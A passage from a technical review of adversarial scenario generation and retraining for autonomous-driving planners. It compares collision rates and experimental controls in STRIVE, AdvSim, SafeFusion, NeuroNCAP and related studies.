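The damage to regular driving is larger than it appears from the overall collision rate, because log replay and starting the ego vehicle off the lane map make some crashes unavoidable. Even with the best setting chosen separately for each scene, the planner would crash in 3.2% of scenes. The collision rate above that minimum doubled, from 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points.

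The remaining crashes on challenging scenes were also more severe. Their average impact speed rose from 10.5 to 13.9 m/s, which means about 75% more energy for the same vehicles. It is much more likely that some of these crashes got faster than that tuning only prevented the slowest ones. In the 35 test scenarios, the speeds of the original 24 crashes add up to about 252 m/s and those of the remaining 18 to about 250 m/s. If the other crashes had stayed the same, the six prevented ones would have averaged only 0.3 m/s.

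Rempe and colleagues attribute the worse regular driving to the planner becoming too aggressive. The tuning procedure allows this because it selects the setting with the fewest collisions and considers acceleration only to break ties. The tuned planner may have escaped some frozen attacks by speeding up, though they do not list the chosen speeds and thresholds. Speeding up would be the opposite of the overcautious stopping seen in some fine-tuned policies.

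### A separate setting for dangerous scenes

To restore the planner's performance in regular driving, Rempe and colleagues gave it a second set of hyperparameters, tuned only on collision scenarios. A neural network uses the last two seconds of traffic and the map around each vehicle to select which set the planner uses. They trained the network on regular scenes and more than 1,000 generated collisions.

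With this switch, the collision rate on regular scenes returned to 4.6%, and the crash speed on challenging scenes fell back to 10.9 m/s. The collision rate on challenging scenes was 54.3%, which is one more crash across the 35 scenes than with the single combined setting. The switch therefore kept most of the safety gain without making regular driving worse.

The team also tested a perfect switch, which changes to the second set two seconds before the intended collision. It did no better on collisions, so failure to recognise danger was probably not the main problem. A bigger limitation was that one emergency setting had to cover every kind of attack. For each test scenario, at least one of the 432 settings avoided the crash, but no version of the planner in the table avoided even half of the crashes. Some successes of individual settings may have been due to lucky timing, so a planner that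 chose among more modes might not do as well as they suggest.

In principle, a neural planner does not need a separate switch, because it can respond differently to different observations. Diffusion Planner, for example, kept almost all its progress on ordinary drives after Zeng and colleagues retrained it. But this works only if the planner's input distinguishes dangerous scenes from ordinary ones. AIM-BEV receives a single frame, which can lack that information, so training it on dangerous examples may also change how it drives in harmless scenes. The two seconds of motion that STRIVE's classifier receives would help a planner distinguish the two kinds of scene.

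*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) applies a similar idea to an existing driving policy. When the estimated risk is high, a gate lets a second network modify the policy's trajectory. In one hazardous scene from nuPlan, another dataset of recorded driving, the second network shifted the trajectory left three times to leave more room beside a neighboring vehicle. The original policy took over again at 9.9 seconds.

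### Crashes that no setting could prevent

With every setting, the planner crashed in most of the tuning scenarios that involved a head-on collision, a hit from behind or a vehicle arriving from the front right. Rempe and colleagues attribute this to the planner's inability to change lanes. If a car comes towards it in its own lane, the planner can brake but cannot move out of the way. Head-on crashes were also the most common type that STRIVE generated, probably because the optimiser kept finding this weakness.

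The improvement table leaves these failures out because the test set contains only scenarios that at least one setting could avoid. Across all the attacks STRIVE found, the tuned planner's collision rate would be higher than 51.4%. Fixing the excluded failures would require a new manoeuvre. The same problem can arise in imitation learning if the expert lacks the necessary manoeuvre, as in KING, where the expert never swerves.

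*Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) reports a grid search on *PDM*, another rule-based planner, which can shift its path sideways. Scenarios from C-STRIVE, a variant of STRIVE, moved the search towards settings with more frequent lane changes. These settings helped against oncoming cars and rear-end attacks, where only a sideways move avoids the crash. The paper attributes this shift to C-STRIVE's very aggressive attackers, which often hit the ego vehicle earlier than intended. The best setting depends on the generator, so a planner tuned on one generator's attacks may handle another's poorly.

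### The lane-graph planner in later work

STRIVE's planner has since become a common test subject, usually under the name "lane-graph planner". In *Safe-Sim*, Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues attacked it alongside a planner trained by behaviour cloning. They criticise earlier generators, including STRIVE, for traffic that does not respond to the planner, and in their own simulator all vehicles replan twice a second. The adversary hit the lane-graph planner in 34.3% of scenes and the imitation-learned one in 38.8%. Despite these similar rates, the two drove very differently, with the lane-graph planner's average acceleration, 1.62 m/s², three times that of the imitation-learned planner. A remedy that works for one may therefore do little for the other, but Chang and colleagues did not test this because they retrained neither planner.

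In *Evaluation as Evolution*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did try to improve the lane-graph planner. Their generator uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into traffic trajectories in small steps. The generator selects a few vehicles that are on course to come close to others, and a small language model rejects those that could not plausibly interfere with the ego vehicle. At each diffusion step, the generator steers the remaining vehicles towards a crash, with a strength the researchers can set.

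In each round, the generator attacks the current planner, and the researchers update the planner on the resulting scenes. The generator then attacks the updated version in the next round. Guo and colleagues call the update fine-tuning, but they set the hyperparameters by grid search, so for this planner the term seems to mean much the same as it does in STRIVE.

The evaluation of the tuned planner used the nuScenes scenes from tuning and a disjoint set, at attack strengths of 1.0 (matched) and 2.0 (increased). On the tuning scenes, failures fell by 100% at strength 1.0 and by 42.84% at 2.0. On the disjoint scenes, they fell by between 30% and 37.5%. The smaller reduction on the disjoint scenes suggests that much of the improvement at matched strength was specific to the tuning scenes.

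These are all relative changes, and Guo and colleagues report neither the underlying failure rates nor the number of test scenes. In a separate comparison at strength 2.0, the original planner crashed in 51.43% of runs. If it crashed at a similar rate in the disjoint scenes, the tuned planner would still crash in about a third of them. Preventing three of ten crashes and three of eight would produce the reported reductions of 30% and 37.5%, so the counts may be very small.

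The test attacks were probably at least partly new. At each replanning step, the simulator regenerates the other vehicles' motion from the ego vehicle's current state, so the attackers can respond when the tuned planner drives differently. This makes the test harder to pass by lucky timing than STRIVE's fixed scenarios. But Guo and colleagues do not say explicitly that they selected the attackers and planned the attack again for the tuned planner. They also report no matched control and no test of regular driving, where STRIVE's simple tuning had worsened performance.

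Their acceleration figures do not fill this gap. They report that average acceleration rose by 27.11% on the tuning scenes at strength 1.0 and fell by 97.85% and 130.91% on the disjoint ones. They conclude that the planner drives more cautiously in unfamiliar scenes, but an average magnitude cannot fall by more than 100%. If positive values instead mean improvement, −130.91% would mean that acceleration more than doubled, which suggests harsher driving.

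Guo and colleagues also attacked BITS, a hybrid policy that learned part of its driving by imitation. At strength 2.0, BITS crashed in 25.71% of runs, half as often as the lane-graph planner. Its average impact speed was higher, at 19.7 m/s compared with 2.1 m/s for the lane-graph planner. They fine-tuned only the lane-graph planner, so their experiment does not show whether fine-tuning on the same attacks would make a policy like BITS safer.

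## AdvSim, the driver's risk field planner and SafeFusion: retraining on altered or synthetic scenes

Three teams working outside CARLA retrained learned planners using altered recordings or synthetic traffic on real maps. Their experiments differ from KING's in that one planner already had a collision penalty in its loss, another never trained on the adversarial scenes, and the third was no longer trained by imitation.

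### AdvSim: moving one vehicle in a LiDAR recording

In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) attacked planners that take point clouds from a laser scanner (LiDAR) as input. From 5,000 recordings of driving in North American cities, they picked six-second stretches in which other road users could easily get in the ego vehicle's way. An optimiser then changed the starting state, acceleration and steering of one nearby vehicle over 75 trials per scene. After each change, a simulator deleted the vehicle's original LiDAR points, filled in the background and added the vehicle in its new place, accounting for the area it now hid from the scanner. The attack can therefore cause errors in perception as well as planning. In one scene, the ego vehicle hits a crossing pedestrian after the optimiser changes how a nearby bus moves.

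The main retraining experiment used P3, a planner that Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*. P3 predicts which parts of the road other road users will occupy over the next five seconds, samples candidate trajectories and picks the one with the lowest cost. It learns the cost from human driving with a max-margin loss, which in simplified form is

$$L = \max_{\tau}\,\big[\, f(\tau_h) - f(\tau) + l_{im}(\tau) + l_{col}(\tau) \,\big]_+$$

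Here $f$ is the planner's cost, $\tau_h$ is the human's trajectory and $\tau$ is any candidate. $l_{im}$ is the candidate's distance from the human's trajectory, $l_{col}$ measures how badly the candidate collides, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The loss reaches zero only when every candidate's cost exceeds that of the human's trajectory by at least $l_{im}+l_{col}$. If two candidates are equally far from the human's trajectory and one of them hits a car, the loss requires a larger margin for the one that hits the car. KING's loss would treat the two errors alike. P3 therefore learns both by copying the human and from a collision penalty.

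The labels were the human driver's original trajectories. Wang and colleagues could reuse them because they had rejected every altered path that would hit the human-driven car, so each scenario already had a collision-free solution and needed no separate expert. But the human was reacting to the other vehicle's original path. If that vehicle now cuts in, the label still shows the human-driven car continuing as before, perhaps with very little room to spare. A planner could therefore avoid hitting the altered vehicle by reproducing the recording and ignoring that vehicle.

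The test set contained 409 recorded scenes and their altered versions. The control had the same 10,000 extra training iterations, but on difficult real scenes.

| Retraining data | Collisions, original scenes | Collisions, altered scenes | Distance from the human after 5 s, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 32.0% | 6.63 m |
| Difficult real scenes (matched control) | 7.0% | 21.1% | 5.98 m |
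| AdvSim scenes | 7.3% | 17.7% | 5.72 m |

Retraining on AdvSim scenes cut the collision rate on altered scenes by 14.3 percentage points, but a control retrained without any attacks cut it by 10.9. The 3.4-point difference is about 14 crashes, or 1.2 standard errors if the results are treated as independent samples. Both retrained versions did slightly better than the unretrained planner on the original scenes, so there is no sign that training on the attacks harmed driving in recorded traffic.

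The control probably did so well on the altered scenes partly because the optimiser had aimed them at the original P3, the same weakness as in KING's frozen test. Scenes aimed at three other planners avoid this problem. On these, retraining cut P3's collision rate from 6.8% to 5.3%, from 14.0% to 11.6% and from 13.1% to 10.8%, reductions of 17% to 22%, compared with 45% on the scenes aimed at P3. The control had cut collisions on unaltered scenes by 18%, so extra practice on difficult traffic could explain the whole improvement on the other planners' scenes. Wang and colleagues do not report the control's results on those scenes, and they did not generate new scenes to attack the retrained P3.

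The tests were also open-loop. P3 received one second of LiDAR data and produced a five-second plan, which the team checked for collisions without letting P3 replan. A planner that would have braked two seconds later, when the other car cut in, was still scored on its original plan.

Wang and colleagues also attacked a planner trained purely by imitation. It crashed in 20.4% of the original scenes and 25.2% of the altered ones, but they did not retrain it.

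### The driver's risk field: finding a weakness, then writing new labels

In *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, Du, Acerbo and colleagues (2022) retrained a purely imitation-learned planner adapted from Urban Driver, which was developed at Lyft and takes a map and the positions of other vehicles as input. The adapted planner learns from Lyft's recordings with an L1 loss. During training, it drives for a few steps before the loss compares its driving with the human's, so it practises recovering from its own errors, much as in DAgger.

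The driver's risk field is a mathematical model of a human driver. It represents where the driver expects to be as a field along the road ahead, which is strongest near the car and widens with distance. To calculate the driver's perceived risk, the model multiplies the field at each point by a penalty, 2,500 for an obstacle and 500 for ground off the road, and adds up the results. It then sets a speed that keeps this risk below a threshold. Changing a few parameters makes the modelled driver aggressive instead of cautious.

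To attack the planner, Du and colleagues let this model control the speeds of nearby vehicles, which kept to their recorded paths. Each vehicle was either aggressive or cautious, so five vehicles allow 32 combinations. The search ran the combinations with the planner driving and kept the one that produced the closest traffic and the most accidents. The attack was therefore specific to this planner, but it could change only the timing of the other vehicles.

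It was also weak. In 1,250 four-second scenes, collisions rose from one under log replay to eight, seven of them from behind. The team concluded that the planner was too passive when another car approached from the rear, and they created new labels to correct this. They took recorded trajectories in which a vehicle followed the ego vehicle and had an aggressive version of the risk-field driver drive the ego vehicle's path at a different speed. A master's thesis of the same title (Du, 2022) gives the procedure step by step, and no step uses the generated scenes. The team used those scenes to find the weakness and test the result, while all the retraining data came from altered ordinary recordings.

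The paper presents this as a cycle that can continuously improve a planner, but it reports only one round, with 30 hours of training followed by two hours of retraining. It therefore does not show whether a second round with newly generated scenes would help. Du and colleagues also do not say whether they repeated the search against the retrained planner. Their illustrated example uses the same generated scene before and after retraining, although the vehicles in it can still adjust their speeds to the ego vehicle.

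| | Collisions, log replay | Collisions, generated scenes | Aggressive-driving events, log replay | Aggressive-driving events, generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1 | 8 | 56 | 60 |
| After retraining | 1 | 5 | 100 | 111 |

The drop of three crashes is less than one standard error, and there was no control with two extra hours on unaltered recordings. The change in driving style is much clearer. Events in which perceived risk passed a high threshold nearly doubled, in ordinary traffic as well. Du explains that the planner now speeds up when followed, which brings it closer to the vehicle ahead. This caused no frontal collisions, but four seconds leaves little time for one to develop.

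Some of the rear-end collisions may also come from the traffic model. In one braking test in the thesis's appendix, the human driver began to slow down about 150 m before stopping, while the risk-field driver braked hard in the last 25 m. Teaching the planner to speed up to avoid a car that brakes this late would compensate for a fault in the simulation and reduce the gap to the car in front.

### SafeFusion: learning from collisions without a label

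Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, used a planner called Hydra-GT, which receives the true positions of other vehicles and chooses from a fixed set of four-second trajectories. They built this set by grouping 700,000 trajectories from nuPlan. For each training scene, a simulator tries every trajectory in the set and scores it for collisions, progress, comfort and other criteria, and the network learns to predict these scores. The network normally also learns to favour the trajectory closest to the human's. SafeFusion, the team's training method, removes this imitation term because a synthetic collision has no safe human trajectory to copy.

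The collisions come from a pipeline called CollisionGen. The team wrote text prompts describing crashes, and the language model GPT-4o converted each prompt into the approximate position, speed and manoeuvre of every vehicle. A generative network then placed the vehicles on a real map and gave them trajectories. Of 53,510 generated scenes, 2,268 contained a collision involving the ego vehicle and passed checks on lane-keeping. In 1,902 of these, at least one of the planner's candidate trajectories avoided the crash. The team used 1,702 of those scenes for training and 200 for testing. CollisionGen does not target a particular planner, so the original Hydra-GT, unlike AIM-BEV, does not start at a 100% collision rate. However, the test scenes come from the same generator as the training scenes, and their traffic does not react to the ego vehicle.

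In the table below, the total score is a product, so an at-fault collision with a moving vehicle reduces a scene's score to zero.

| Version | No at-fault collision, synthetic scenes | Comfort, synthetic scenes | Total, synthetic scenes | Total, regular driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-GT with imitation | 0.480 | 0.375 | 0.266 | 0.831 |
| Hydra-GT without imitation | 0.530 | 0.140 | 0.336 | 0.833 |
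| SafeFusion (no imitation, plus collision scenes) | 0.625 | 0.175 | 0.415 | 0.832 |

The reported 56% improvement is the rise from 0.266 to 0.415. Almost half of that rise, 0.070, came from dropping the imitation term before the planner had trained on any synthetic collisions. The collision scenes account for at most the other 0.079, a 24% improvement over the version without imitation. At-fault collisions fell from roughly 94 to 75 of the 200 test scenes, a drop of just under two standard errors. Even this may overstate the effect of the data, because SafeFusion trained for 100 more epochs and no control trained as long on regular scenes alone.

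The proportion of collision scenes in training mattered. When Wang and colleagues merged the two datasets, the total synthetic score was 0.346. Collision scenes would have made up less than 2% of the merged data, since *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the same regular training set at about 100,000 scenes. The synthetic score rose to 0.415 when Wang and colleagues drew about one training batch in eleven from the collision scenes. At one batch in six, it was no better, at 0.411, and the regular score fell to 0.802, mainly because the planner made less progress.

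This test supports the claim that SafeFusion maintains regular driving at the chosen ratio. The at-fault collision score fell from 0.981 to 0.980 and progress from 0.761 to 0.755, while comfort stayed perfect. The harsh manoeuvres seem confined to emergencies.

Wang and colleagues also report that the total score on difficult real scenes rose from 0.264 to 0.400. But they had chosen these scenes because Hydra-GT collided or came too close to colliding in them, so the score had little room to fall. Across all the regular test scenes, the share that passed the time-to-collision check was 94.8% before retraining and 94.7% after. About as many new failures must have appeared in other scenes as retraining repaired.

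### Copying a safe trajectory and penalising an unsafe one

A label shows the planner one way through a scene, and the planner copies its flaws. Du and colleagues' planner learned to follow more closely because its labels did. In AdvSim, the labels did not depend on where the altered vehicle went, but P3's collision term did, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of copying the labels from the effect of the collision penalty. Better labels help, although Seyam and colleagues found that always braking hard reduced collisions about two thirds as much as their solved escapes did.

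A penalty can steer the planner away from many bad choices at once. SafeFusion's comfort scores suggest that dropping imitation may have helped partly because the imitation term kept the planner on smooth, human-like trajectories in scenes where only a hard manoeuvre would avoid the crash.

Human driving is still useful in the real scenes of the training data. Tian and colleagues tested this on GTRS-Dense, another planner that scores a set of candidate trajectories. Their simulated scenes displaced the ego vehicle from its recorded path and did not contain adversarial traffic. With real data only, removing the imitation term lowered the driving score from 38.3 to 37.6 for a smaller image network and from 41.9 to 38.8 for a larger one. When they added simulated scenes and kept imitation on the real ones, expert labels for the simulated scenes made almost no difference. The smaller network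 scored 46.1 with labels and 45.9 without, and the larger scored 47.7 with and 48.0 without. Tian and colleagues conclude that rewards alone work even better, but only the larger network scored higher without labels. The results support the weaker conclusion that a scoring planner may not need labels for its synthetic scenes if it still imitates people in real ones.

Work on recorded traffic also favours combining imitation with a safety objective. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained driving policies at Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Behaviour cloning did much worse when trained only on the most dangerous 1% of scenes than on all of them, which suggests that fine-tuning an imitator mostly on critical examples is risky. Adding reinforcement learning, with a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, made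 training on that 1% work well. On the hardest test scenes, the combination had 38% fewer failures than imitation alone, and it also beat reinforcement learning alone. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), a planner that learns costs for possible trajectories had the fewest collisions when its loss combined distance from the expert with a safety term.

None of these teams trained the same planner on the same adversarial scenes once with labels and once with penalties, so the size of the advantage is unknown for the kind of retraining KING uses. AIM-BEV could not use SafeFusion's method directly because it has no set of candidate trajectories to score. It would need a collision term that works on its own output, like the overlap loss in ChauffeurNet.

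## Fifty generated scenes for each of two camera-based planners

Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two planners that work from camera images, whereas AIM-BEV and Hydra-GT receive the true positions of other vehicles. Both camera-based planners had learned mainly by imitating the human drivers in nuScenes. SparseDrive's collision rate in a simulated crash test fell from 28.0% to 12.2% after fine-tuning on 50 generated scenes. DiffusionDrive's fell from 37.5% to 19.2% after fine-tuning on its own set of 50.

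### Crashing into cars the planner has detected

The crash test comes from *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) and is built on 14 nuScenes recordings. A neural renderer generates the camera images for the ego vehicle's current position, the planner responds with a trajectory, the ego vehicle follows it briefly, and the renderer generates the next images. Each scene contains one other vehicle, which the ego vehicle will collide with after about four seconds if it keeps its speed and steering angle. The other vehicle stands in the ego vehicle's lane (stationary), drives towards the ego vehicle in that lane (frontal) or crosses from the side (side). Its starting position, heading and speed vary a little from run to run, but it never reacts to the ego vehicle.

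Each run gets a score:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if there is no collision} \\ 4\cdot\max(0,\; 1 - v_i/v_r) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ is the impact speed there would have been without any reaction. The overall score and collision rate are averages over the three scenario types, weighted equally.

Ljungbergh and colleagues first ran the test on UniAD and VAD, two older camera-based planners. UniAD usually detected the other car, but its raw plans led to a crash in 88.6% of runs. In the stationary scenes, it crashed 87.8% of the time, while a simple rule that braked for anything UniAD detected in a corridor ahead crashed only 9.6% of the time. The planner therefore had the information it needed to avoid most of the crashes in these scenes.

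Seyam and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the newer planners. They counted the other car as detected if the planner's recall for it was at least 0.5 while it was 5 to 35 m away. By that measure, DiffusionDrive had detected the other car in 95.9% of its collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8%. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the shares were still 89.3% and 92.5%. Late detection doesn't seem to explain the collisions either, since both planners had a recall of 0.84 beyond 15 m.

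Seyam and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in planning, and they retrain only the planning head, the part of the network that turns the perceived scene into a trajectory. But a planner can detect a car and still mispredict where it will go. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which UniAD detected a car on its right, predicted that it would turn off, and failed to yield when the car overtook instead. This would count as a planning failure under the diagnosis by Seyam and colleagues. Retraining the head can fix such errors only if its input features still contain enough information about how the other car is moving.

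### How the fifty scenes are made

Rendering one scene, a clip of 5.4 seconds from six cameras, takes about 1.4 GPU-hours. An attack needs around sixty trials, and a gradient-based search would also have to differentiate through the renderer. Seyam and colleagues therefore attack a differentiable stand-in, or surrogate:

$$\hat{\pi}(b) = f_{head}(A_\theta(b))$$

The function $f_{head}$ is an exact copy of the planner's own planning head, with its weights frozen. The input $b$ holds the true positions and past motion of the other vehicles, the lanes, the ego vehicle's state and the navigation command. A small network $A_\theta$, the adapter, converts $b$ into the kind of features that the head normally receives from the cameras. It learns to do so on nuScenes by minimising

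$$\lVert A_\theta(b) - c \rVert^2 + 0.1\,\lVert \hat{\pi}(b) - \tau \rVert^2$$

where $c$ stands for the features that the real planner computed from the images and $\tau$ for the trajectory it chose.

On 5,119 nuScenes validation samples, the surrogate's trajectory was on average 0.62 m from SparseDrive's, and the human driver's was 0.61 m from it, so on distance alone the surrogate resembles the planner no more than the human does. Collisions are better evidence that the surrogate imitates SparseDrive. SparseDrive's plan led to a collision in 1.6% of all samples, but in 60% of the samples where the surrogate's plan did. For DiffusionDrive and its surrogate, the figures were 1.3% and 67%. Some of this agreement probably comes from crowded scenes that are hard for any planner. The surrogates also missed a little under half of the real planners' collisions, but this matters less because the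 search has to find only some of a planner's weaknesses to produce training data.

The attack resembles KING's, but with a single attacker. The objective pulls the attacker towards the surrogate's planned path, makes it arrive there at the same time as the ego vehicle, and keeps its steering and acceleration realistic. The gradient passes through the surrogate, so it includes the ego vehicle's reaction, which KING's shortcut leaves out.

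Such a search tends to find the same attack each time it is run. To get more variety, Seyam and colleagues use MAP-Elites, which sorts solutions into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. Their five-by-five grid sorts attacks by angle of approach and time gap at contact, and each cell keeps the attack that comes closest to the ego vehicle. This forces the search to explore different kinds of attack, but only the closest attack in each scene's grid goes into the training set, so the final 50 for each planner aren't guaranteed to be varied. The attacks against SparseDrive include cut-ins, head-on approaches and cars braking in front, while those against DiffusionDrive are mostly cut-ins.

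A second search keeps the attack fixed and covers a grid of possible escapes, from braking to accelerating and from left to right. The escape with the most clearance becomes the expert label. The 15% of attacks that have no adequate escape are discarded at this step.

MagicDriveV2, a video generator trained on nuScenes, then renders the surviving scenes. For one planner, the search takes about 30 GPU-hours and the rendering about 70. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a search with the real planner in the loop would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours. In the rendered videos, the original SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26 of its 50. The other attacks worked on the surrogate but not on the planner, though training on their labels can still make the planner keep a wider distance.

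Fine-tuning runs for 30 epochs with perception frozen, on a mix of 13.6% generated samples and regular nuScenes driving.

### Collision rates against three other kinds of training scene

Seyam and colleagues compared their attacks with three alternatives that used the same number of scenes (50), renderer and fine-tuning recipe. The table gives NeuroNCAP collision rates, with the standard deviation over three fine-tuning runs.

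| Scenes added to regular data | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None (original planner, no fine-tuning) | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from a displaced position | 23.8% ± 2.5 | 34.7% ± 3.7 |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | 17.9% ± 1.0 | 34.3% ± 1.5 |
| Challenger-style near misses | 19.1% ± 0.9 | 38.8% ± 4.5 |
| Attacks on the same planner | 12.2% ± 0.8 | 19.2% ± 4.6 |

The recovery scenes contain no attacker and displace only the ego vehicle. SimScale does much the same with far more data. The near misses come from Challenger's generator. A diffusion model trained on ordinary driving proposes paths for one vehicle, and a scoring function favours those that pass close to the recorded ego vehicle without touching it. The human's recorded path therefore stays safe and serves as the label, so the planner learns to drive on as if the threat were absent. Xu and colleagues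 built Challenger for testing and state in the paper's 2026 version that the videos are not meant for training deployed systems.

Nobody fine-tuned either planner on regular nuScenes data alone, so there is no matched control. This matters less than it would have in KING, because NeuroNCAP's scenes were not selected for making SparseDrive or DiffusionDrive crash. In KING, regular data alone prevented many of the frozen crashes. The alternatives also act as partial controls, since all of them included the same kind of extra training on regular data. DiffusionDrive still crashed in 38.8% of runs after training on the near misses, so the extra training cannot explain a drop of 18 points unless the near misses did harm that cancelled a large benefit from the regular data. By the same reasoning, the results with the recovery scenes suggest that extra training accounts for perhaps 4 of the 16 points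 for SparseDrive.

The spread between fine-tuning runs is too small to explain the advantage of the planner's own attacks, but it does not capture the uncertainty from the small number of test scenes. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that NeuroNCAP's 20 combinations of scene and scenario type share only 14 scenes. Hundreds of runs with slightly different starting positions do not make up for having so few scenes.

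SparseDrive's score in side scenarios rose from 3.40 to 4.91. Since a collision lowers a run's score by 1 to 5 points, side collisions must have fallen from at least 32% of runs to at most about 9%. Its score in stationary scenarios reached the maximum of 5. Nearly all its remaining crashes are therefore frontal, and given its overall collision rate of 12.2%, it must still crash in 27% to 35% of frontal runs.

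On those frontal runs, training on the attacks on SparseDrive gave a score of 4.01, lower than the 4.13 from the scripted scenes and the 4.28 from the near misses. Almost all of the attacks' overall advantage over the scripted scenes came from side collisions, and the script contained no crossing cars. For SparseDrive, a script that added crossing cars as a third scenario type might have done nearly as well.

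That explanation doesn't work for DiffusionDrive, which did best on all three scenario types after training on the attacks generated against it. Its frontal score rose from 3.22 to 3.86, compared with 3.30 after training on the scripted scenes, even though the scripted scenes included oncoming cars and the generated attacks included almost none. The reason is unclear. Seyam and colleagues think most of the attacks were cut-ins because DiffusionDrive is particularly weak against them, but before fine-tuning, the planner crashed in 57% of the frontal runs, more than in any other type. The search may have missed head-on attacks because the surrogate handles them better than the real planner does, or the escape filter may have removed them.

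### How close "always brake" comes

To compare labels, Seyam and colleagues kept the scripted scenes and changed only the trajectory that DiffusionDrive was trained to copy. The collision rate was 37.5% before retraining. It fell to 34.3% with labels from CEM-Diffusion, an expert that refines samples from a model of human driving, to 33.1% with a label that always brakes as hard as possible, and to 30.8% with solved escapes.

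The 2.3-point gap between braking and the solved escapes may be noise. Seyam and colleagues give no spread for this comparison, and DiffusionDrive's standard deviation in the main results was between 1.5 and 4.6 points. They say braking did well because the scenes are simple, with one attacker and no cross traffic, so stopping is usually enough.

NeuroNCAP also rewards braking, because it gives full marks for any avoided collision and does not measure whether the car reaches its destination. Without changing UniAD's weights, Xiong and colleagues attached a monitor that predicts collisions from the planner's internal features. At the first alarm, the car braked to a standstill and stayed there. The overall collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%, with rates of 0.6% in the stationary scenes and 14.8% in the side scenes. Even the frontal collision rate fell from 85.2% to 55.6%, although Ljungbergh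 and colleagues had designed those scenes so that only steering would avoid the crash.

The main table's comparison of attacks with scripted scenes also reflects a difference in labels, because the scripted scenes had CEM-Diffusion labels and the attacks had solved escapes. With the same kind of label, the advantage of DiffusionDrive's own attacks over the scripted scenes shrinks from 15.1 points to 11.6, which is still large.

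### Training on attacks against the other planner

If the attacks exploit weaknesses specific to one planner, fine-tuning on them should help that planner more than another. Seyam and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each planner on the scenes generated for the other.

| Scenes generated against | SparseDrive after retraining | DiffusionDrive after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
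| DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

Each planner had fewer collisions after training on its own set of scenes than after training on the other's. If one set were simply better, both planners should have done best on it. Luck in fine-tuning is also an unlikely explanation, because for each planner, all three runs on its own scenes scored higher than all three runs on the other's. If the origin of the scenes made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 20 for one planner and 1 in 400 for both.

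The size of the effect differs greatly between the two planners, though. SparseDrive kept 12.3 points of its 15.8-point improvement when it trained on DiffusionDrive's scenes, while DiffusionDrive kept only 6.7 of its 18.3 points on SparseDrive's scenes. DiffusionDrive's resulting collision rate of 30.8% is the same as with the scripted scenes and solved labels, so scenes generated to attack SparseDrive helped it no more than scripted ones did. Seyam and colleagues conclude that safety-critical training data is planner-specific. That holds for DiffusionDrive, but most of SparseDrive's improvement did not depend on which planner the attacks targeted.

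It is also unclear why the scenes are specific to one planner. The attacks may exploit fine details of one planning head, or DiffusionDrive may just need a lot of cut-ins. A set of cut-ins generated against SparseDrive would help distinguish these explanations. Seyam and colleagues generated only one set of 50 scenes for each planner, so the size of the effect could change with another set.

Other results suggest that camera-based planners share many weaknesses. Xu and colleagues selected Challenger scenes in which one planner's plan led to a collision and tested three other planners on them. Depending on the pair, the second planner failed in 45% to 85% of the scenes. Xu and colleagues do not give the second planner's failure rate on unselected scenes, so some of this overlap may only mean that the scenes were hard. Theocharous and colleagues generated 100 scenes without targeting any planner.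 These scenes cut SparseDrive's collisions by 46%, close to the 56% that Seyam and colleagues achieved with targeted scenes.

However, the absolute collision rates in those two experiments are not comparable. The original SparseDrive crashed in 28.0% of NeuroNCAP runs in Seyam and colleagues' test, 52.7% in Theocharous and colleagues' test, and 93.9% in *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), which introduces a rival planner. The results differ most in the stationary scenes, where SparseDrive's score in Seyam's test implies a collision rate of at most 6.5%, compared with 56.3% in Theocharous's and 93.4% in *ImagiDrive* (2025).

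One possible cause is post-processing, which can change a plan before the car executes it. The 93.9% figure is for plans without post-processing, but SparseDrive normally rescores its candidate trajectories to avoid predicted collisions. In the original NeuroNCAP test, post-processing alone lowered UniAD's collision rate from 88.6% to 68.7%. Whatever the cause, the choice of set-up can change SparseDrive's collision rate by more than any of the retraining did, so only comparisons within one experiment mean much.

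### Open-loop scores and regular driving

Seyam and colleagues also tested the planners' three-second plans in open loop, once on Challenger's near misses and once on regular nuScenes driving. The last column gives the average distance between the plan and the human driver's path.

| Planner and added scenes | Collisions, NeuroNCAP | Collisions, Challenger | Collisions, nuScenes | Distance from human, nuScenes |
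|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, original | 28.0% | 1.00% | 0.094% | 0.609 m |
| SparseDrive, near misses | 19.1% | 0.87% | 0.135% | 0.689 m |
| SparseDrive, own attacks | 12.2% | 0.86% | 0.088% | 0.668 m |
| DiffusionDrive, original | 37.5% | 1.67% | 0.079% | 0.574 m |
| DiffusionDrive, near misses | 38.8% | 0.63% | 0.080% | 0.580 m |
| DiffusionDrive, own attacks | 19.2% | 1.02% | 0.071% | 0.580 m |

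DiffusionDrive's training sets rank in nearly the opposite order on Challenger and NeuroNCAP. Training on near misses produced its lowest collision rate on Challenger and its highest on NeuroNCAP. Training on its own attacks halved its closed-loop collisions but led to a worse Challenger result than any of the three alternatives. Choosing training data by the Challenger score would therefore have favored near misses, which did not improve closed-loop safety.

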